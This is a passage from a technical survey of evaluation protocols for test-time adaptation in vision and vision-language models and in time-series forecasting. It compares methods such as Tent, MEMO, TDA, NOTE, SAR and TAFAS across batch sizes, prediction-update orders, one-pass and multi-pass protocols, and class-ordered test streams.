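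In *The Illusion of Progress?*, Sheng, Liang and colleagues (2025) in effect ran a large version of this test. They mixed adversarial examples, images with tiny alterations designed to cause mistakes, into streams from ten datasets. CLIP alone scored 55.9% with or without them, as expected for a model that treats each image separately. TDA's average fell from 58.1% to 56.5%, although it processed one image at a time. The effect was largest on EuroSAT, where one version of DMN, a method that keeps a memory of earlier images, fell from 35.8% to 14.8%, compared with CLIP's 23.1%.

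Other averages barely changed. DynaPrompt carries its prompts from image to image, and its average rose from 56.8% to 56.9%. Predictions can change in both directions and leave the average almost the same, so the test has to check each one.

### Batch size, altered copies and observed test points

A paper may describe any of three numbers as a "batch" of images. Batch size is the number of test inputs that a method processes together. The number of altered copies is how many versions of one input the method creates. The number of observed test points is how many test inputs could have affected the prediction. The table shows that knowing one of these numbers tells you little about the others. Its averages are for a stream of 50,000 images.

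| Method | Batch size | Altered copies per image | Average observed test points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMO | 1 | 64 | 1 |
| Episodic Tent | 64 | 0 | 64 |
| Online Tent | 64 | 0 | About 25,000 |
| OriTTA | 1 | 0 | About 25,000 |

The notation is also confusing. In the MEMO paper, $B$ is the number of altered copies of a test image, so $B = 64$ means 64 copies of one image. Huang and colleagues list a batch size of 64 for both C-TPT, a variant of TPT, and BATCLIP, which updates CLIP's normalization layers, but the C-TPT batch contains 64 views of one image while the BATCLIP batch contains 64 different images.

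Copies of one test point also provide different information from separate test points. Sixty-four crops of one foggy photograph show how stable the model's prediction is, but they all contain the same scene and fog, unlike 64 separate photographs.

Results from Zhang and colleagues allow a rough comparison on ImageNet-C. Minimizing entropy on one test image, without copies, gave a ResNet-50 an mCE of 70.4. MEMO, with 64 copies of the image, gave 69.9, and episodic Tent, with 64 different images, gave 64.7. Tent's figure also reflects how it handles the BN statistics, since it is the only one of the three methods that discards the training values.

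Methods that observe more test points do not always have lower error than methods that use more augmented copies of a single point. On RVT*-small, a vision transformer designed for robustness, MEMO reached 40.6 mCE with one test point per prediction, while BN adaptation reached 44.3 with 256 and online Tent reached 46.8 with about 25,000 on average.

### History and augmentation in TTA-VLM

Sheng and colleagues' TTA-VLM benchmark compares eight episodic and seven online methods for vision-language models on 15 datasets. The episodic methods are single-point methods because they adapt to one image and then reset. Each uses 64 views of the image, one lightly altered and 63 made with AugMix, which blends several alterations. The online methods also use a batch size of 1, but they learn from earlier images. On EuroSAT, they have observed about 4,050 test points on average when they make a prediction.

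Some online methods also use AugMix copies, which Sheng and colleagues say readers should take into account. They therefore ran DMN with and without these copies, and labelled the version without them DMN^W. The table gives accuracies for CLIP with a ResNet-50 as its image network. The fine-grained average covers ten datasets, most of which require telling apart classes within one subject, such as flower species or aircraft models. ECALP links test images and class descriptions in a graph and passes label information along the links.

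| Method | Earlier test images | AugMix copies | Fine-grained average | EuroSAT | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | No | No | 55.84% | 23.68% | 21.84% |
| TPT | No | Yes | 57.80% | 28.41% | 26.45% |
| TDA | Yes | No | 58.10% | 31.15% | 22.88% |
| DMN^W | Yes | No | 57.99% | 37.75% | 21.88% |
| DMN | Yes | Yes | 58.10% | 31.06% | 30.55% |
| ECALP | Yes | No | 59.38% | 30.22% | 22.29% |

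The ImageNet-A results do not show that access to earlier test images helps, even though DMN, which has that access, scores 4.1 points more than TPT. DMN^W has the same access but scores almost exactly the same as unadapted CLIP. Adding AugMix copies then raises accuracy by 8.7 points. ZERO, a single-point method that takes a vote among the most confident copies, reaches 29.87%, close to DMN's score.

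On EuroSAT, most of the gain comes from earlier test points. DMN^W improves on CLIP by 14.1 points, and adding AugMix copies reduces that gain by 6.7 points. TDA and ECALP, which don't use these copies, also beat TPT on this dataset.

The same comparison with two other image networks supports the ImageNet-A result. History alone adds at most 0.3 points on either network, and copies add another 11 to 12. The harm from copies on EuroSAT is less consistent. They subtract 6.6 points with ViT-B/32 but add 0.5 with ViT-B/16.

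The quality of the stored labels probably explains part of the difference between the datasets. EuroSAT has about 800 images per class, so a memory can keep only the few that CLIP classifies most confidently. ImageNet-A has fewer than 40 per class, and CLIP misclassifies nearly four in five, so the memory contains many wrong labels.

The results are less clear on the fine-grained average. Sheng and colleagues conclude that online methods consistently beat episodic ones on these datasets, but with the ResNet-50, the episodic method TPT averages 57.80%, higher than three of the seven online methods. EuroSAT has a large effect on the average. Without it, TPT and TDA are level at 61.1%, and DMN^W's lead over CLIP shrinks from 2.2 points to 0.8, while ECALP still leads with 62.6%.

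These results also limit the broader claim in *Advancing Reliable Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models under Visual Variations* (2025) that methods with caches generally adapt better than methods that tune prompts. TDA beats TPT on EuroSAT, but TPT is 3.6 points ahead on ImageNet-A.

### What "test-time evidence" includes

Huang and colleagues compared more than 20 methods for CLIP in a shared codebase. They conclude that gains come mainly from "test-time evidence" and from reliable ways to judge predictions without labels, while heavy optimization adds less. Their term "evidence" covers both copies of the current image and information from other test images. These two sources have to be separated before the finding can be used to draw conclusions about observed test points.

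The experiments behind the conclusion tested two single-point methods on ImageNet-A: TPT, which tunes a prompt, and TPS, which shifts the class embeddings. Making more copies of the test image raised accuracy by up to 3.8 points for TPT and 7.5 for TPS. Keeping only the most confident 10% of copies, instead of all of them, added 3.0 and 7.7 points. Taking 20 gradient steps instead of one added 4.1 points for TPT and 0.7 for TPS. Changing the copies therefore mattered much more than adding gradient steps for TPS, but for TPT, extra steps helped about as much as extra copies. Every prediction used one test point, so these experiments do not show whether observing more test points would help.

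On the fine-grained datasets with ViT-B/16, the five methods with the highest average accuracy all store information from earlier images. Their averages ranged from 66.5% for TDA to 69.4% for OnZeta, which keeps running estimates of what each class looks like. TPS was the best single-point method at 65.2%, and unadapted CLIP scored 63.8%. On four variants of ImageNet, including ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R, however, TPS had the best average, 63.0%.

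Huang and colleagues suggest that the specialized classes in fine-grained datasets differ greatly from what CLIP learned in training. A method can learn what such a class looks like from other test images, but not from copies of a single image. The EuroSAT results in TTA-VLM are consistent with this.

The size of the advantage is less certain because OnZeta and ECALP also used several text descriptions per class instead of the default one. Sheng and colleagues gave every method the same single description in their main tables. With the ResNet-50, OnZeta averaged 57.6% in their benchmark and 60.6% in Huang and colleagues' benchmark, while TDA's averages differed by only 0.1 points. The extra descriptions may explain part of OnZeta's lead.

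DMN's scores differ even more between the two benchmarks. On ImageNet-A with the ResNet-50, Huang and colleagues report 22.1% for DMN. Sheng and colleagues report 30.6% with AugMix copies and 21.9% without them, which suggests that the 22.1% comes from a version without copies. DMN observes the same number of test points in all three cases, so that number cannot explain the gap.

It is unclear how many test points each OnZeta prediction uses. Huang and colleagues write that they "average predictions over 5 random online orders". If they averaged the accuracies of five separate runs, each prediction used about half the test set on average. If they combined the five predictions for each image, each combined prediction would depend on about 97% of the test set, because any other image has a 1 in 2 chance of coming later in one order and a 1 in 32 chance of coming later in all five. OnZeta would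 then be close to a whole-set method despite its batch size of 1.

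## Deciding when each prediction is made

A model that keeps learning during a test can give different answers for the same input at different times, so the evaluator has to decide which answer to score. Wang and colleagues used Tent to adapt a digit classifier from photographs of house numbers to handwritten digits. The unadapted model had an error of 18.2%. When they scored each prediction as it was made during one pass over the test images, the error was 12.5%. When they ran all the images through the final model after the pass, it was 10.0%. Both runs trained on the same images for one pass, so the 2.5-point difference comes from when the predictions were made.

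### Four orders of prediction and update

The simplest order is to predict first and update afterwards. Each input gets its prediction on arrival, and the model trains once a batch has accumulated:

```
for each batch X:
    for each input x in X, as it arrives:
        output predict(model, x)
    model = update(model, X)
```

An input's own update comes too late to change its score, and no later input can change it either.

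A method can save computation by predicting and updating from one forward pass, meaning one run of the batch through the network:

```
for each batch X:
    P = predict(model, X)
    model = update(model, loss(P))
    output P
```

The weight update still comes too late to change the predictions for the current batch. But the method can't predict anything until it has the whole batch, and if the network uses batch statistics, every input in `X` affects every prediction in `P`.

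Other methods update first and then predict again on the same batch:

```
for each batch X:
    model = update(model, X)
    output predict(model, X)
```

When a method updates before predicting, an input's own update affects its score. The update uses no labels, so the method still has no access to the right answer. MEMO works this way with a batch of one. Any method that resets after each batch must update first, since otherwise it would discard every update before using it to make a prediction.

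Whole-set methods train on all the test inputs, often for several epochs (rounds through the data), and only then predict:

```
repeat for E epochs:
    for each batch X in the test set:
        model = update(model, X)
for each batch X in the test set:
    output predict(model, X)
```

| Order | Can an input's own weight update affect its score? | Can later inputs affect its score? |
|---|---|---|
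| Predict, then update | No | No |
| Predict and update from one forward pass | No | Only those in the same batch, through batch statistics |
| Update, then predict again | Yes | Only those in the same batch |
| Train on the whole set, then predict | Yes | Yes |

Whole-set Tent could do better than online Tent because it has trained on the images it is scored on, or because even its first prediction comes from a fully adapted model. Wang and colleagues tested this by adapting Tent on separate images with the same shift. With equal numbers of images, the errors from adapting on the separate images and on the scored images differed by less than 0.1 points. With the full separate set, which was larger, the error on CIFAR-100-C fell from 37.3% to 34.2%. For Tent, the amount of training before a prediction matters much more than whether that training included the input. This can't be true of MEMO,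 which learns only from the input it is predicting on.

### Which order Tent uses

By default, Tent uses one forward pass to predict and then update its weights. Wang and colleagues explain that the update "only affects the next batch (unless forward is repeated)". They chose this order because it adds only one gradient computation per test point.

In *tent.py*, a copy of the program that credits the original repository, the central function likewise runs the batch through the model and stores the outputs. It then computes their entropy, changes the weights and returns the stored outputs. The `steps` setting controls how many times this sequence runs on the same batch. With three steps, the returned predictions reflect the first two updates, and the third affects only later batches.

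Unlike the weight updates, the BN statistics affect predictions for the current batch, because Tent computes them layer by layer during the forward pass. A prediction in the tenth batch uses means and variances from that batch, but scales and shifts learned from the first nine. In the first batch, Tent has not yet updated the scales and shifts, so online Tent gives exactly the same predictions as BN adaptation with a prior strength of zero.

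If Tent's code resets the model after every batch and uses the default of one step, it predicts before it updates the weights, then discards the update before the next batch. No update therefore affects a scored prediction. Results labeled "episodic Tent" would come from plain BN adaptation. To measure the effect of the entropy step, the evaluator needs at least two steps per batch, or one more forward pass after the update.

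Zhang and colleagues give two descriptions of when Tent makes its predictions. In the main text of the MEMO paper, they write that Tent predicts on a batch of 64 inputs "after adaptation", but in the appendix they write that in the online version "prediction and adaptation occur simultaneously". The appendix description matches the published code. The sentence in the main text may refer mainly to the episodic version, although it covers both the episodic and online versions.

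The reported results show that at least one episodic run updated the model before predicting. With a batch size of one, episodic Tent scored 70.4 mCE on the ordinary ResNet-50, while single-point BN adaptation scored 71.4. Both runs handled the BN statistics in the same way, so their scores would have been identical if the entropy step had come after the prediction. The 64.7 mCE for batches of 64 probably reflects the entropy step too, but the paper has no matching run without it.

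For online Tent, predicting before or after each update should make little difference on a long stream. A run of 50,000 images in batches of 64 has 782 batches, so the last predictions reflect 781 updates if they are made before the final update and 782 if they are made after it. For an episodic method that takes one step, the order determines whether each prediction reflects one update or none.

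An evaluator can check whether a method predicts before or after updating its weights without reading the code. The evaluator runs the first batch twice from the source model with the same random seed, once normally and once with the learning rate set to zero. If both runs return identical probabilities, the weight update from an input does not affect that input's score.

### Later inputs in the same batch

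In *Revisiting Realistic Test-Time Training*, Su, Xu and Jia (2022) call a protocol one-pass if no later input can affect the prediction on an earlier one, and multi-pass otherwise. In an extended version of the paper, Su, Xu and colleagues (2023) give the example of a surveillance camera, which must work as soon as it is installed and adapt while in use.

Online Tent breaks the one-pass rule within each batch because the statistics behind each prediction come from the whole batch. With batches of 64, the number of later images that contribute to a prediction falls from 63 for the first image to 0 for the last, with an average of 31.5. Tent is one-pass only if the whole batch counts as a single arrival.

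The delay from predicting in batches depends on how the inputs arrive. A laboratory that scans 64 slides together can predict them together without extra waiting. If a camera delivers one frame at a time, the first frame in a batch of 64 has to wait for the other 63, and the accuracy score does not measure that delay.

A method can use 64 test points for a prediction without waiting for later ones. For example, it could predict each image with statistics from that image and the 63 before it. Reusing the previous batch's statistics would take less computation. This may reduce accuracy only slightly when the shift is steady, since Nado and colleagues lost little accuracy when they reused the statistics of their first 500 images for every later batch.

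TTAC, a method proposed by Su and colleagues, predicts each image when it arrives and updates the model only once a batch has accumulated. They suggest running it on two devices, one for predictions and the other for updates.

### One-pass, multi-pass and altered source training

Su and colleagues also ask whether a method needs changes to the source training. TTT++, for example, adds a second task to the original training, in which a contrastive branch learns to match altered versions of the same image. It then continues this task on the test images. This is an extra assumption because it requires the training data and another training run, which takes a lot of compute for a dataset the size of ImageNet. Someone who has downloaded a finished model may be unable to retrain it this way.

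Changing the training also changes the model before any adaptation. Zhang and colleagues show this with TTT, an earlier method that trains the model to recognize rotated images as well as their classes. On CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set for the CIFAR-10 classes, their ordinary network had an error of 18.4% and TTT had 15.9%. But the network trained with the extra task already had an error of 16.7% before adapting. Of the 2.5-point improvement, 1.7 points came from the different training and only 0.8 from test-time adaptation. A fair table therefore includes each source model's score before adaptation.

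Combining the answers to the two questions gives four protocols. The table shows the errors Su and colleagues report on CIFAR-10-C, where the unadapted ResNet-50 had an error of 29.15%. A dash means they report no result.

| Method | One-pass, ordinary training | One-pass, altered training | Multi-pass, ordinary training | Multi-pass, altered training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BN adaptation | 15.49 | – | 15.70 | – |
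| Tent | 14.27 | – | 12.60 | – |
| SHOT | 13.95 | – | 14.70 | – |
| TTT++ | 13.69 | 13.00 | – | 9.80 |
| TTAC | 10.94 | 10.69 | 9.42 | 8.52 |

The ranking of Tent and SHOT depends on the protocol. SHOT is slightly better in one pass, but Tent is 2.1 points better when both can train on the whole test set before predicting. Extra passes made SHOT worse here, perhaps because it kept training on its own wrong predictions, but they lowered its error on CIFAR-100-C from 39.10% to 38.10%.

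Su and colleagues' 14.27% for Tent comes from one-pass adaptation of a 50-layer network. Despite the similar numbers, it does not replicate the 14.3% that Wang and colleagues report on CIFAR-10-C, which comes from whole-set adaptation of a 26-layer network. The multi-pass result, 12.60%, is closer to Wang and colleagues' protocol.

### How TTT++ can appear to beat TTAC

Under the protocols their designers intended, TTT++ has an error of 9.80% and TTAC has 10.94%. This 1.1-point gap may not mean that TTT++ is the better method, because TTT++ trained on the whole test set and started from a specially trained model, while TTAC did neither.

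TTT++ appeared to outperform TTAC only because its protocol makes stronger assumptions. Under TTAC's protocol, the error of TTT++ rises to 13.69%, which is 2.75 points higher than TTAC's. Under the protocol of TTT++, TTAC's error falls to 8.52%, which is 1.28 points lower than that of TTT++. TTAC also has the lower error under the one intermediate protocol with results for both methods.

The same results show how much TTT++ gained from each assumption. In one pass, altered training lowered its error by 0.69 points, from 13.69% to 13.00%. Allowing multiple passes lowered it by another 3.20 points. On CIFAR-100-C, altered training helped more, lowering the error by 5.09 points, compared with 1.13 for multiple passes. A correction measured on one dataset is therefore unreliable for adjusting scores on another.

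The four protocols do not separate methods that use stored training statistics from those that do not, and this difference matters for TTAC. TTAC stores the mean and covariance of each class's features in the training data and pulls the test images' features towards them. TTT++ also uses stored training statistics, but Tent and SHOT do not. When Su and colleagues ran TTAC without these statistics, its one-pass error rose from 10.94% to 13.74%, which reduced its lead over SHOT from 3.01 percentage points to 0.21. The same team designed TTAC and adapted SHOT and TTT++ to the one-pass protocol.

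### Keeping a queue of recent images

A one-pass method may still train on an image many times after predicting it. In their one-pass comparison, Su and colleagues let every method keep a queue of 4,096 recent test images and train on the queue for several epochs whenever a new batch arrived. They measured the effect on snow corruption at the highest severity. The table gives errors with one epoch per batch. A method without the queue trained only on the current batch, which had 256 images on CIFAR-10-C and 128 on ImageNet-C.

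| Method | CIFAR-10-C, no queue | CIFAR-10-C, queue | ImageNet-C, no queue | ImageNet-C, queue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BN adaptation | 15.44 | 15.84 | 62.59 | 62.34 |
| Tent | 13.48 | 13.35 | 48.39 | 47.82 |
| SHOT | 15.18 | 13.96 | 51.46 | 46.91 |
| TTAC | 11.91 | 10.88 | 46.64 | 45.44 |

The queue helped SHOT and TTAC most. Both learn from how image features are grouped, and the grouping is clearer in 4,096 images than in one batch. On ImageNet-C, SHOT was 3.1 points worse than Tent without the queue and 0.9 points better with it.

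On CIFAR-10-C, increasing the number of epochs from one to four lowered TTAC's error from 10.88% to 9.96% but raised Tent's from 13.35% to 13.87%.

The queue does not change the number of test points that these three learning methods observe, because earlier images can affect later predictions through the weights with or without it. But it greatly increases how many times the methods train on each image. On CIFAR-10-C, the queue holds 16 batches, so with four epochs per batch a method can train on one image 64 times. A report of a one-pass result should therefore state the queue size, the number of epochs, and the order of prediction and update.

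### Forecasts revised after part of the outcome is known

In time-series forecasting, unlike in image classification, later test inputs contain the labels for earlier predictions. A model that forecasts hourly temperatures at noon will receive the true 3 p.m. temperature three hours later, both as a new input and as the label for part of its noon forecast. The model can legitimately adapt to that value only when forecasting later hours.

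*Towards Principled Test-Time Adaptation for Time Series Forecasting* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examines methods that revise a forecast after some of its outcome is known. One of them, TAFAS, leaves the forecasting model unchanged and trains small correction modules around it. It groups consecutive forecasts into batches and waits until the first part of the outcome has arrived. It then trains the modules on that part and on older forecasts whose outcomes are complete, and forecasts the whole batch again. The scored forecast keeps the original values for the hours that have already passed and uses the revised values for the rest.

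Suppose the model makes a 24-hour forecast at noon, and TAFAS revises it at 6 p.m. The scored forecast then uses the noon predictions for the first six hours and the 6 p.m. predictions for the other 18. Listing this in a table as a 24-hour forecast and comparing it with an unrevised one gives TAFAS six extra hours of data.

It is fairer to compare the revised forecast with a new one that the model makes at 6 p.m., using the same six values as ordinary input. Wang, Xu and colleagues did this for the hours that both forecasts cover, and the new forecast generally had a lower error across several datasets and forecasting models. Many forecasts made at times in between, with fewer of the new values, also did as well as the revised forecast or better. Using the revealed values to train the correction modules was therefore often less useful than giving them to the model as input.

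They propose updating only on forecasts whose full outcome has arrived, which they call matured ground truth. For a 24-hour forecast made at noon on Monday, training can begin at noon on Tuesday. They tested TAFAS under both rules on ETTh1, a set of hourly readings from an electricity transformer, with five forecasting models and four forecast lengths. The original version had the lower error in 13 of 20 comparisons, but the largest difference was about 2.5%. The stricter rule therefore has little effect on TAFAS's error, and it makes the scores easier to interpret.

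Updating too early can matter much more when a method trains on outcomes that lie entirely in the future. *Training on the Future* (Fentazi, Ameur and Ksentini, 2026) compared two rules for when an adaptation method receives the outcome of a forecast. Under a rule common in older online-forecasting studies, the method receives the full outcome one step after making the forecast, when most of the values do not yet exist. Under the causal rule, it waits until all the values have arrived.

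On ETTh2, a related dataset, three simple correction methods had lower error under the early-release rule than persistence, which repeats the last observed value. Under the causal rule, none of them beat persistence, and their ranking changed. One of the methods corrects forecasts using a running average of past errors. With one of the forecasting models, its error was 110% higher under the causal rule than under the early-release rule.

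Fentazi and colleagues also ran TAFAS and three other published methods under the causal rule, using their released code. All four improved on the unadapted model on the ETTm1 dataset. On the other four datasets, the largest statistically significant improvement was 0.5%.

An evaluator can prevent these problems by saving each forecast when the model first issues it, scoring only the saved copy, and withholding each outcome from the adaptation method until all of its values have arrived. If revised forecasts are useful in practice, the evaluator can report them in a separate row of the results table, next to new forecasts made at the time of the revision.

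## Choosing the order and mix of the test stream

In *NOTE*, Gong, Jeong and colleagues (2022) ran BN adaptation on CIFAR-10-C in batches of 64, with the images in two different orders. The error was 21.6% when the images arrived in random order and 73.4% when images of the same class arrived close together, which is worse than the unadapted model's 42.3%. Every prediction used 64 test points in both runs, so the difference comes from which images shared a batch.

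An evaluator makes four choices that affect the comparison: whether the stream has one shift or a mixture; whether its classes arrive shuffled, in blocks, or in unequal numbers; whether the shift changes during the run; and whether the model resets when the shift changes.

### What a batch of 64 contains

Suppose a test set has 1,000 equally common classes. The expected number of classes in a shuffled batch of 64 is

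$$1000\left(1-\left(\tfrac{999}{1000}\right)^{64}\right) \approx 62$$

If the classes arrive in blocks of 100 images, each batch contains only one or two classes. ImageNet-C has 50 images per class for each corruption, so sorting it by class puts two or three classes in each batch.

This matters for the batch mean because a feature's average value differs between classes. A feature that responds to fur, for example, is higher for dogs than for trucks. Let $\tau^2$ be the variance of the class averages and $\omega^2$ the variance within a class. The expected squared error of the batch mean, as an estimate of the mean over all test images, is

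$$\frac{\tau^2+\omega^2}{n} \;\text{ for a shuffled batch,} \qquad \tau^2+\frac{\omega^2}{n} \;\text{ for a batch from one class}$$

If both variances are 0.5, the error for 64 images is 0.016 when they are drawn at random and 0.508 when they all come from one class. The 64 images from one class give about the same error as two images drawn at random, and adding more from that class barely reduces it.

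The error also removes useful information. A batch of dogs has a high mean for the fur feature, and subtracting that mean makes each dog look like an average image on that feature. Unequal class frequencies have a milder effect of the same kind, pulling the mean towards the common classes even in a shuffled stream. Mixing 15 corruptions keeps the classes varied but leaves only about four images of each corruption in a batch, so the mean averages over 15 shifts, as in the shuffled-corruption control described earlier.

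Some methods also assume that the classes are balanced. SHOT's information-maximization loss rewards a model for being confident about each image and for spreading its predictions over many classes. It maximizes

$$H\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i\Big) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} H(p_i)$$

where $p_i$ is the prediction for image $i$. A model that is certain and correct about every image scores about 4.1 on a shuffled batch of 64, close to the 4.2 it would get if every image had a different label. On a batch from one class, the same perfect model scores 0. It could raise its score to 4.2 by giving each image a different label, which would make at least 63 of them wrong.

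### How class order affects Tent and LAME

Tent also needs varied batches, even though it has no balancing term. Boudiaf, Mueller and colleagues (2022) explain why in *Parameter-free Online Test-time Adaptation*, using an example with two classes. Lowering the entropy moves the decision boundary away from the images in the current batch. If the first batches contain only one class, the boundary keeps moving until it has passed the images of the other class, which the model then misclassifies when they arrive. In their test on a class-ordered stream, the model collapsed at two of three learning rates, and the entropy curves did not clearly show which runs were failing.

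Their own method, LAME, leaves the network unchanged and corrects its output probabilities within each batch. It starts from the model's probability $q_{ik}$ that image $i$ belongs to class $k$ and repeats this update until the values settle:

$$z_{ik} \propto q_{ik}\,\exp\Big(\sum_j w_{ij}\,z_{jk}\Big)$$

The weight $w_{ij}$ is 1 when the features of images $i$ and $j$ are close neighbours and 0 otherwise, which pushes the predictions for neighbouring images towards the same class. This works well if the neighbours share a class, but in a shuffled batch of 64 images from 1,000 classes, only about 6% of images share a class with any other image in the batch.

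The results fit this explanation. Boudiaf and colleagues tested LAME on four shuffled streams and three ordered ones, two of which came from video. LAME raised accuracy on the ordered streams by 6.7 points on average, and by as much as 15 points on ImageNet-V2 sorted by class. It did not help on the shuffled streams, where its accuracy was at worst about 0.5 points below the unadapted model's.

### NOTE

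During source training, NOTE replaces the BN layers with layers that normally use the stored statistics but partly correct them when an image's own statistics differ by more than a set margin. During testing, it keeps a memory of 64 images, balanced across predicted classes and spread evenly over time, and updates the model from this memory after every 64 inputs. It can classify images one at a time, but it is a streaming method because of these updates.

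Gong and colleagues used a ResNet-18 and the highest corruption severity. They created the correlated CIFAR-10-C stream with a Dirichlet distribution, whose concentration parameter (0.1 here) controls how strongly the classes cluster in time. They also tested on a real sequence, KITTI driving video with added rain. The table gives errors.

| Method | CIFAR-10-C, shuffled | CIFAR-10-C, class-correlated | KITTI video |
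|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 42.3% | 42.3% | 12.3% |
| BN adaptation | 21.6% | 73.4% | 35.4% |
| Tent | 18.8% | 76.4% | 39.6% |
| LAME | 44.1% | 36.2% | 11.3% |
| NOTE | 20.1% | 21.1% | 10.9% |

The problem also occurs in video that hasn't been artificially sorted, where BN adaptation nearly tripled the error. LAME and NOTE improved results on KITTI by less than the variation between runs.

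Most of NOTE's gain on CIFAR-10-C comes from the altered layer. With that layer and no memory, the error was 24.6% in both orders, so the layer accounts for 17.7 of the 21.2 points gained on the correlated stream. Order made no difference because the layer corrects each image using only that image. But the layer requires training the source model differently, which gave NOTE an advantage over the other methods in the table.

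### SAR

Niu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World*, argue that batch normalization is a major cause of these failures and recommend networks with group or layer normalization instead. Entropy minimization can still collapse on these networks, so their method, SAR, skips images with high-entropy predictions and looks for weights that can change slightly with little effect on the entropy of the remaining predictions.

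The class-ordered stream has 1,000 steps of 100 images each, and each step favours one class. In the most extreme version, all 100 images come from the favoured class. The table gives accuracies on ImageNet-C at the highest severity for this class-ordered stream and for a shuffled mixture of all 15 corruptions.

| Network | Method | Classes in order | 15 corruptions mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, batch norm | No adaptation | 18.0% | 18.0% |
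| | MEMO | 24.0% | 23.9% |
| | Tent | 2.1% | 2.3% |
| ResNet-50, group norm | No adaptation | 30.6% | 30.6% |
| | Tent | 22.0% | 13.4% |
| | SAR | 37.2% | 38.3% |
| ViT-Base, layer norm | No adaptation | 29.9% | 29.9% |
| | MEMO | 39.1% | 39.1% |
| | Tent | 47.3% | 16.5% |
| | SAR | 58.0% | 57.1% |

MEMO's accuracy is almost the same in both columns, as expected for a single-point method. Tent fails on both streams when the model uses batch normalization. On the transformer, it works on the class-ordered stream but fails on the mixed one, perhaps partly because the mixed stream is much longer (750,000 images). Niu and colleagues attribute this failure to instability when entropy minimization runs for a long time. At severity 3, Tent reached 70.2% on the same kind of mixture, close to SAR's 70.7%, so the failure also depends on how severe the corruptions are.

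SAR², a follow-up method in *Adapt in the Wild*, adds a loss that discourages the model from favouring a few classes. Applied directly to a batch from one class, this loss could push apart images of the same class. SAR² therefore applies it to one average feature per predicted class and fills in missing classes from a running memory of earlier images.

### UniTTA's 36 scenarios

These papers use different streams, which makes their results hard to combine. *UniTTA* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2024) generates many streams with one procedure, a Markov chain, in which the state of the next image depends only on the current state. A state can be a class or a corruption. If the current image has state $i$, the next image has the same state with probability $\alpha_i$. Otherwise, the next state is chosen from the others with equal probability.

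With $n$ states, $\alpha_i = 1/n$ gives independent draws, and $\alpha_i = 1$ keeps the stream in one state until its images run out. Between these values, images from the same state arrive in runs that average $1/(1-\alpha_i)$ images. The default for classes is 0.95, which gives an average of 20 images in a row, so a batch of 64 from 1,000 classes would contain about four classes. The default for corruptions is 0.85, which gives an average of about seven in a row.

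Classes and corruptions in the test stream can each be independent, correlated or in uninterrupted blocks, and each can be balanced or imbalanced. This gives six settings for each, or 36 combinations. The researchers ran 24 of them, leaving out the 12 with uninterrupted blocks of one class, which they consider rare in practice.

The table gives errors on CIFAR-10-C for four scenarios with balanced classes and corruptions. "In sequence" means all images with one corruption arrive before the next corruption begins.

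| Method | Shuffled classes, corruptions in sequence | Shuffled classes, corruptions mixed | Correlated classes, corruptions in sequence | Correlated classes, corruptions mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 43.5% | 43.5% | 43.8% | 43.5% |
| BN adaptation | 21.0% | 34.2% | 49.4% | 57.0% |
| Tent | 24.0% | 59.4% | 70.3% | 83.2% |
| LAME | 45.1% | 44.6% | 41.4% | 40.5% |
| NOTE | 22.6% | 24.5% | 31.8% | 38.5% |

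Correlated classes hurt BN adaptation more than mixed corruptions do, and the two together are worse than either alone. Class imbalance matters less. With classes shuffled and corruptions presented one after another, making the most common class ten times as frequent as the rarest raised BN adaptation's error from 21.0% to 26.2%.

The correlated scenarios are less useful for measuring imbalance, because in this Markov chain a class's frequency is proportional to its average run length. When the most common class arrives 20 images at a time, the rarest arrives two at a time. The imbalanced stream is therefore also better mixed, which may explain why BN adaptation's error is lower on it (41.5%) than on the balanced one (49.4%).

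Averaged over all 24 scenarios, LAME had less error than the unadapted model, by 0.9 points on CIFAR-10-C, 5.6 on CIFAR-100-C and 3.7 on ImageNet-C. NOTE had 13.1 points less error on CIFAR-10-C but 14.5 points more on CIFAR-100-C and 9.5 more on ImageNet-C. The benchmark uses standard pre-trained networks, so NOTE may have lacked the altered source training that gave it most of its advantage in the original paper. Class-correlated streams make up half the weight of these averages, and LAME is usually slightly worse than no adaptation on a shuffled stream.

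### When class order helps

Du and colleagues also propose COFA, a method that makes the value of class order easy to see. It averages the features of the current image with those of the previous one before classifying:

$$p_i = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{w^\top(z_i + z_{i-1})}{2} + b\right)$$

Here $z_i$ is the current image's feature vector, and $w$ and $b$ belong to the unchanged classifier. On CIFAR-100-C with correlated classes and corruptions in sequence, COFA lowered the error from 46.6% to 32.9%. With shuffled classes, it raised the error from 46.4% to 70.8%, because the previous image nearly always belonged to another class. A version that uses the average only when it makes the model more confident still raised the error on the shuffled stream, to 51.6%.

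On the correlated stream, COFA gained 13.8 points by observing two test images per prediction, while BN adaptation observed 64 and lost 29.9 points. Knowing that neighbouring images probably share a label can help more than seeing many extra images. Using this information is legitimate if images will arrive in a similar order in practice, but a results table should include a note that the information came from the stream's order.

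Mixing the corruptions further lowered COFA's error on the correlated stream, to 28.5%. In the mixed stream, a badly damaged image often follows a mildly damaged one of the same class, which may make the previous image more useful.

### Changing shifts and resets

A changing shift is a problem mainly for methods that carry information over from earlier batches. BN adaptation computes new statistics for each batch, so it adjusts as soon as a new corruption fills the batch. NOTE adjusts more slowly because it gives each update of its statistics a weight of 0.01. After an abrupt change, it needs 69 updates to replace half of the old statistics, which takes about 4,400 of the 10,000 images that CIFAR-10-C has for each corruption. Its memory also samples evenly over time, so without a reset, about half of the stored images would still come from the first corruption at the end of a second one of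 equal length.

Changes can also be gradual. In their survey of online methods, Wang and colleagues describe streams in which a corruption starts at severity 1 and increases step by step to the highest level. They distinguish the standard protocol, which restores the source model after each shift, from continual adaptation, in which the method receives no signal that the shift has changed.

Resetting a method at each new corruption therefore gives it information that is not in the images, namely when each of the 14 changes in a run through 15 corruptions occurs. The resets make no difference to single-point methods and almost none to batch methods, but they can determine whether a streaming method works, as they did for Tent in the experiment by Hwang and colleagues described earlier. In UniTTA's continual stream on CIFAR-100-C, with shuffled classes, Tent had an error of 81.1%, compared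 with 36.2% for BN adaptation. Both use statistics from the current batch, so Tent's higher error came from the updates it carried forward.

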